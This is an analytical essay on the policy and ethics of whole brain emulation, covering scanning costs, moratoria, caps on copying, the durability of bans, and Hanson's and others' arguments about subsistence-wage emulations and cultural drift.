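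Brain scans are expensive, but the price is falling. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original roundworm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and at $1 it would cost $86 billion. Schons believes that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that this would cost billions and take up to 17 years.

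*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. This suggests that scanning or cell modelling will be the last problem solved, which would make a sudden arrival more likely. If researchers solved both problems tomorrow, each emulation would still need thousands of chips, so there would be few emulations. But Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Twenty more years of progress in chips could create a very large hardware overhang, with enough computing power to run many emulations soon after the first.

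### Moratoria, stages and licences

A moratorium would ban running human emulations until a fixed date or until governments met certain conditions. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about a moratorium until 2040 on creating any computer system capable of subjective experience. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. The arguments for it included having more time to prepare, and those against included the risk that such minds would arrive later, when more was at stake. The sample probably over-represents people who consider digital minds important.

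A ban on emulations that ended in 2040 might expire before anyone could build one. Sandberg's model gives a 2.4 per cent chance of human emulation before then and, if it ever arrives, an even chance that it does so by 2064. It would make more sense to keep the ban until inspectors could, for instance, find 99 out of 100 hidden test programs. However, a government that never wanted emulations could then keep the ban forever by refusing to fund the inspectors.

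How the ban ended would matter as much as how long it lasted. If the same budget could run 243 times as many emulations after a ten-year ban, lifting the ban overnight would cause the sudden transition that governments wanted to avoid. They could instead permit 1,000 copies at first and double the limit every year, reaching 250,000 after about eight years, but they would have to enforce the limit throughout.

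The law would also have to define emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only has to match its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in her style without containing her memories. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though its feasibility is uncertain. A law that covered only emulations might not cover a model that imitated a worker well enough to replace her.

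Requiring success with animals first would delay research less, because many researchers already plan to work this way. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies to learn which biological details matter. The forum post argues for scanning at least one whole mouse brain before a human one, because researchers who found they had missed an important molecule could not scan the same brain again.

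How much warning an emulated mouse would give of human emulations depends on the bottleneck. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so if computing power were the only obstacle and kept tripling every two years, a human emulation would follow about 13 years later. If computing power were already cheap, the gap might last only as long as it took to scan a human brain. The emulated mice might also need protection. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of animal emulations uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them.

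To learn how emulated people would react to being copied, which mice could not show, a government might license a small population, such as 100 volunteers who each run for ten subjective years. If none had a mental breakdown, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about three per 1,000 subjective years. They could also test inspection methods and ask the volunteers what rules they wanted.

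A trial with 100 licensed emulated workers would reveal little about wages, because they would not face competition from unlimited copies. It would also be hard to end, because the volunteers would be people with a claim to keep running. The government would therefore have to fund their endowments before the trial started.

Restricting access to scans would target the most conspicuous stage of creating emulations. The forum post estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, even with faster equipment than researchers now use for such detailed maps. Inspectors could hardly overlook a project of that size. But limiting scans would not limit how many times each one could be copied, and allowing very few scans would increase the chance that a handful of people became the templates for all emulations.

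Cheaper computing would probably make the transition less gradual. If scanning or cell models are the last technology to be ready, faster chips enlarge the hardware overhang. If computing is last, faster chips bring emulation forward and make the number of emulations grow faster. In a 2010 summary, Sandberg instead suggests speeding up scanning and neuroscience. He also mentions deliberately slowing chip progress, but asks who would want to do that.

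Speeding up emulation research might be fairly cheap, since the forum post puts its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. However, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research would produce powerful partial emulations along the way, and that its findings about the brain could help people build dangerous AI. Sandberg also expected emulation research to speed up AI, but thought this might be relatively good because an early AI would have less hardware to run on.

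### Would a ban last?

The ban on human reproductive cloning is an encouraging precedent. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

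Few people had much to gain by breaking the ban on human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a cloned human would need some twenty years to grow up, whereas a copied lawyer could start work at once. A ban on emulation might hold as well while each copy cost millions of dollars a year, but the temptation to break it would grow as the cost fell. Years of early compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the ban would last.

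AI developers' voluntary pauses have been much shorter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company chose when to resume, and its competitors had no duty to stop. Such a pause might be long enough to fix a security fault, but not to negotiate a treaty.

A ban could also drive the work into secrecy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited in breach of Chinese rules. In a secret emulation project, scanning a brain would be harder to hide than the computing that followed. A project that stole a scan and used published cell models would need only a computing cluster, which might look like an ordinary data centre. Even a ban that every government supported could leave the first emulations in the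 hands of whoever was most willing to break it, with nobody outside the project to protect them.

### What delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have survived as emulations, if an emulation counts as the same person. Very few could benefit at first, because each scan would be expensive. But a ban that stopped all research would also delay the time when scans become cheaper. If 10 million people a year would eventually have chosen a scan at death, a five-year delay would deny about 50 million people that chance.

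A ban only on running emulations would lead to fewer deaths than a broader ban, because scientists could keep improving their scanners. Scanning already takes place after death, on chemically fixed tissue, so people who died during the ban could have their brains preserved for later, though nobody can be sure that preservation keeps everything an emulation would need. But more scans and finished models would accumulate under the narrower ban, making a sudden transition more likely when it ended.

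Delaying emulations may also be pointless if other AI takes the same jobs first. The forum post predicts AI with general human-level ability within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with human emulation arriving later. Caviola and Saad's respondents also thought the first digital minds would most likely be machine-learning systems. If such a system could do a lawyer's work for $5 a year, employers would not pay $10 for an emulation. A ban on emulations would then not protect wages, and minds without leisure could still take over the economy.

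Advanced AI could also shorten the time governments have to write rules. According to the forum post, human emulation would still take at least about a year with AI's help, because laboratories would have to grow test neurons, validate their methods on animals and process a human brain. A government that had counted on decades of slow research might then have only about a year.

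## Arguments for leaving the competition alone

All of these remedies assume that unrestricted copying would do enough harm to be worth preventing. Hanson and others have given reasons to doubt this. Some say that emulations could live well on subsistence wages, or that a limit on copying would prevent good lives. Others expect people's values to survive the competition, or fear that too little competition is also dangerous. Still others think enforcing limits would do more harm than low wages.

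### Would subsistence lives be bad?

Poverty hurts humans largely through hunger, illness, cold and squalor. An emulation that earns exactly its running cost need not suffer any of these. It has no body that could starve or fall ill, and a beautiful virtual house costs very little compared with the hardware that runs its mind. Hanson also expects employers to copy people who like working hard. Few of us would pity a healthy woman who enjoys her job, lives somewhere lovely and has good friends, even if she has no savings.

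Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, a discussion of *The Age of Em*, adds that Hanson's emulations would have little crime or unemployment. He quotes Hanson advising readers who dislike this future to look at it through the eyes of its typical residents and listen to their criticisms of us. Hanson thinks those residents may differ from us as much as we differ from farmers, or farmers from foragers.

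Alexander replies that people value more than material security. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that breeds and drugs people into contentment, also have plenty of food, little crime and full employment. But he concedes that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to a world where everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day because employers have selected people who feel that way.

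Alexander is more worried about what employers could do to their workers' minds. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to the body. An emulation has no body, and if a treatment damaged its mind, the employer could restore a saved version. Alexander imagines a worker whose dose is increased when he starts thinking about philosophy on the job. Employers might also control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, since such a worker might never want to think about anything except the task.

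A worker like that might sincerely report being happy, but the report would be weaker evidence than the same words from an ordinary person. Hanson's case is therefore strongest for emulations that closely resemble the people who were scanned, and weaker with each edit, because we know roughly what it is like for a person to be busy and to enjoy their work.

Bostrom's worry about drudgery is that workers who spend their lives "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" might be content and still miss most of what makes life worth living. Hanson expects emulations to keep friends and fall in love, so he and Bostrom partly disagree about what makes people productive. If a year of runtime costs $10, a mind that spends 5 per cent of its runtime with friends costs $10.53 for each year of work. The friendships lower the cost of its output if they raise output per working hour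 by more than 5.3 per cent.

Low wages also leave emulations insecure. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson himself writes that digital minds on subsistence wages could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as our ancestors did several centuries ago. An emulation's daily life could be pleasant and still end suddenly. If an emulation had a 5 per cent chance each subjective year of being unable to pay its rent, it would last about 20 subjective years on average.

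### Counting the lives that a limit prevents

If subsistence lives are good, preventing them is a loss. Hanson made this point against Hughes, and the worked example shows how much it matters. Write u₁₀ for the welfare of a copy during a year at a wage of $10, and u₂₀ for its welfare during a year at $20, with zero meaning a life that is neither good nor bad for the copy. Free copying produces more total welfare than a cap of 250,000 if

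1,000,000 × u₁₀ > 250,000 × u₂₀

that is, if

u₂₀ < 4 × u₁₀

The cap is better only if doubling the wage makes each copy more than four times as well off. That condition is much harder to meet at higher wages.

| Yearly wage | Copies | How many times better off each copy must be |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 694,000 | 1.44 |
| $20 | 250,000 | 4 |
| $40 | 62,500 | 16 |
| $100 | 10,000 | 100 |

These figures assume an elasticity of 2. A copy at $20 would need to be 2.8 times as well off if the elasticity were 1.5, and 8 times as well off if it were 3.

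The comparison may be easier to judge in terms of leisure. Suppose each copy under the cap earns $20 for a year's work and spends the extra $10 on a second year of runtime, which it takes as leisure. The cap then produces 250,000 years of work and 250,000 years of leisure, while free copying produces a million years of work. The cap is better if a year of leisure is worth more than three times as much to the copy as a year of work. This might be true of someone who finds her job barely tolerable, but it is unlikely to be true of the enthusiasts whom Hanson expects employers to copy.

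The cap does worse still if permit holders, rather than the copies, receive the scarcity rent. Each of the 250,000 copies then lives on $10, and the cap eliminates three quarters of the copies' total welfare without improving any of their lives. The lost output also counts against the cap. But if a year at $10 is worse for a copy than not existing, the argument reverses, and preventing each copy is a gain.

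Many people reject this way of counting. If only existing people have rights, as Hughes argued, the 750,000 missing copies have no claim to weigh against the interests of those who exist. On that view, the cap needs only to make the remaining copies better off. Most people who hold it still believe it is wrong to create miserable lives, which is another reason for them to prefer fewer copies. If 1 per cent of copies were miserable at either wage, free copying would create 10,000 miserable lives and the cap 2,500. But they should object to a cap that starts after the million copies are running, because it would end the lives of existing people.

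A compromise is to count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose a year at $10 is worth 5 units of welfare and a year at $20 is worth 8. With no threshold, free copying produces 5 million units and the cap produces 2 million. With a threshold of 4, each copy contributes only its welfare above 4, and both policies total a million units. With any higher threshold below 8, the cap comes out ahead.

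Someone might also doubt that the millionth copy of one tax lawyer adds as much value as the first. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith noted that people recoil from a universe filled with repetitions of one thing, even if that thing is a utilitarian's ideal. This objection is strongest for identical copies that live similar days, and weaker if copies of the same person go on to lead very different lives.

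### Working now and playing later

Bostrom fears that minds that love music will lose out to minds that only work. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's reply that anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend them, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. On this view, a mind that loves music can work as hard as any other now and enjoy music later.

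Christiano explains why creatures inclined to help others have rarely gathered power first and helped later. Animals follow drives and habits instead of planning backwards from a distant goal, so those inclined to help did so at once and lost ground to those that gathered power. Minds that can plan over long periods would not have that handicap. Christiano also thinks competition favours patience, because patient investors eventually own most of the wealth.

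Carl Shulman made a similar argument about settling space. A civilisation that wanted to create happy lives could first spread almost as fast as one that cared only about spreading. Its spacecraft would need extra instructions about what to do once the spreading was over, but these would weigh almost nothing. Since the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, the race would end before this tiny handicap could matter.

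In the earlier example of an economy that doubles monthly, a clan that reinvested everything for a year would be 64 times as rich as one that spent half its returns on music. If it then started spending on music, it could afford 64 times as much as the other clan.

The general idea is that agents with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. Carlsmith, following Christiano, calls this the "strategy-stealing assumption", and thinks it may well be false. Agents who refuse to lie or steal have fewer strategies available, and those who stop to reflect may lose to those who don't. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which makes no sense for anyone who wants to use the galaxy. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage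 in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about a fifth.

The argument from patience is harder to apply to emulations. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour someone uses from the things they value. For example, a parent who hires a guard to protect her children can have the guard work all night while the children sleep. But in a clan of emulations who love music, the workers are the same people whose lives the clan hoped to improve. To keep up with a clan that only works, the music lovers would have to fill the economy with copies of themselves who never play.

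They might also lose the wish to play. If their values drifted by 1 per cent per subjective year, as in the earlier example, only about one in 23,000 would still want to play music after running for a calendar year at a thousand times human speed.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that emulation would let people preserve whole human minds and consult them about later choices. A clan could store one music lover and wake her when the competition ended. But the clan's working members would control the resources by then, and they might ignore her.

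In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik doubts that digital minds could easily keep their goals. A mind's goals may depend on many interacting parts, with no single place where someone could lock them. Digital minds would also be easier to alter than human brains, and competition would push them to improve themselves quickly, with fewer checks.

Tomasik accepts that concern for others may not disappear, since some altruists will compete as hard as anyone. But he expects it to remain a minority value, because corporations and states can plan strategically too. He doubts that thinking about the next million years would help altruists much against people with influence over governments today. Selfish people who expect to live for billions of years would also have reason to be patient. He guesses that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces will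 look something like the balance among today's elites.

Hanson is less hopeful about present values than Christiano, but he still opposes stopping the competition. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post, he predicts that our distant descendants will understand that they simply want more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He sees no way to avoid it except stopping evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and risk slow decay. He doesn't think avoiding the outcome justifies that.

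### Would art and play survive as signals?

Art and play might also survive as signals of quality that are hard to fake. A clan might give concerts, for example, to show customers that its members are talented and have time to spare, which a struggling clan could not do.

Bostrom's main reasons for doubt were that copies do not need to attract mates and that auditors could inspect minds directly. He noted that professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. An employer could also run a test copy for an hour at a cost of about a tenth of a cent.

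Even if expensive displays survived, they might not be worth having. Bostrom writes that they might be like the nightingale's song or more like the croak of a toad. He gives the example of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, whose chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth.

Some good things may be more closely tied to success than art is. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether every intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing useful abilities. Cooperation might survive because it helps those who cooperate succeed, though he notes that this gives the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. He doubts that beauty is closely tied to success, since missiles are efficient but not especially beautiful.

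### Hanson on cultural drift

Since 2024, Hanson has argued that humanity already has too little selection. He calls the problem cultural drift, meaning that customs and values keep changing while little removes the harmful changes. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave that year at Manifest, a forecasting conference. He claims that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same holds for cultures. Over the last couple of centuries, the world's many cultures have merged into far fewer. War and famine have also become rarer, so a culture that makes a serious mistake is less likely to disappear. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he can no longer stay loyal to his own culture's key norms.

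A harmful custom is less likely to ruin every culture if there are many independent ones. As an invented example, suppose each culture has a 5 per cent chance per century of adopting a custom that eventually ruins it. A single world culture would have a 40 per cent chance of adopting such a custom within a thousand years. Among 100 independent cultures, about 60 would avoid doing so and could replace the rest.

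In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism among AIs or emulations would select among cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. He warns that people might prevent this by becoming too fond of such minds and protecting them from capitalism, as they protect humans. On this view, required leisure and guaranteed incomes would remove the pressure that corrects mistakes.

Critics reply that a society can correct mistakes without selection. If its crops fail, it can breed better ones without waiting for a rival to replace it. Hanson's remedy also corrects only mistakes that slow growth. If a culture gave up music and grew faster as a result, selection would favor the change. And selection works only if some minds fail. An emulation that earns just enough to subsist may lose its hardware if it fails, so it is hard to argue that the competition will be both comfortable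 for participants and harsh enough to reform their culture.

Free copying may not produce more variety either. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* predicts that cheap travel and communication will push digital minds towards a single world culture, though the change from biological humans to digital minds might itself force many cultural changes. If a few clans filled most jobs, the members of each would also share their founder's habits. A limit on clan size could therefore increase variety, while a world rule requiring every clan to live the same way would reduce it.

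### When partial enforcement is worst

A restriction might also be worse than the competition it was meant to control. Carlsmith observes that people who want more central control tend to imagine it working perfectly, but may get stagnation, incompetence or the vices of guilds and monopolies. A strong authority could become a permanent tyranny. A weak one might create the hidden slaves Hanson describes and still fail to keep wages up.

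That is less likely when a rule's benefit shrinks gradually as more people evade it. Suppose the state caps copies at 250,000 to raise the wage from $10 to $20.

| Hidden copies | Wage | Share of the intended rise achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $19.07 | 91% |
| 250,000 | $14.14 | 41% |
| 750,000 | $10 | none |

The cap still helps somewhat when half of all copies are hidden, though the hidden copies have no legal protection. Creation deposits are even less vulnerable to evasion, because each funded copy keeps its fund no matter how many creators break the law.

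A ban on minds that do nothing but work is more fragile, because a few hidden minds can multiply. Suppose their number doubles every month and inspectors then find a share d of them. The hidden population grows by a factor of

2 × (1 − d)

each month. If inspectors find 60 per cent, it shrinks. If they find 40 per cent, it grows by a fifth each month, and a single hidden mind becomes 250,000 in under six years. With no inspections, this would take 18 months, so weak enforcement at least delays the outcome. But society has to tolerate searches of private computers for all that time, and the ban fails in the end.

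Restrictions can select for the wrong traits. *On Evolved Values* argues that if a world government decided who could reproduce, evolution would favour whoever was best at gaining influence over it. A widely evaded rule would similarly favour people good at hiding copies. A restriction could still be worth having if this lobbying and hiding did less harm than the behaviour it discouraged.

### Facts and values

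Some of these disputes are about facts. Suppose two people want to maximise total welfare and agree that a year of leisure is worth 5 units. One thinks a year of work is worth 2 units and favours free copying, because 5 is less than three times 2. The other thinks a year of work is worth 1 unit and favours the cap. A trial with emulated volunteers might settle their disagreement, at least for unedited minds. Evidence could also show whether friendship makes workers more productive, whether copied minds keep their goals, and how many hidden copies inspectors can find.

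Other people would still disagree even if they knew all the facts. Suppose everyone accepts that a year of work is worth 2 units of welfare and a year of leisure is worth 5. Someone who cares about total welfare prefers a million copies that always work, while someone who cares about average welfare prefers the cap, under which copies spend half their time on leisure and average 3.5 units a year. Two people might also agree that music would return after a thousand joyless years but disagree about whether it would be worth the wait.

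Alexander and Hanson disagree more about values than about facts. Alexander agrees that our ancestors would have been as horrified by the present as many of us are by a future of emulations. He calls his own values provincial and arbitrary, but wants to defend them anyway. In the passage Alexander quotes, Hanson accepts that readers who reject that future may be staying true to their core values.
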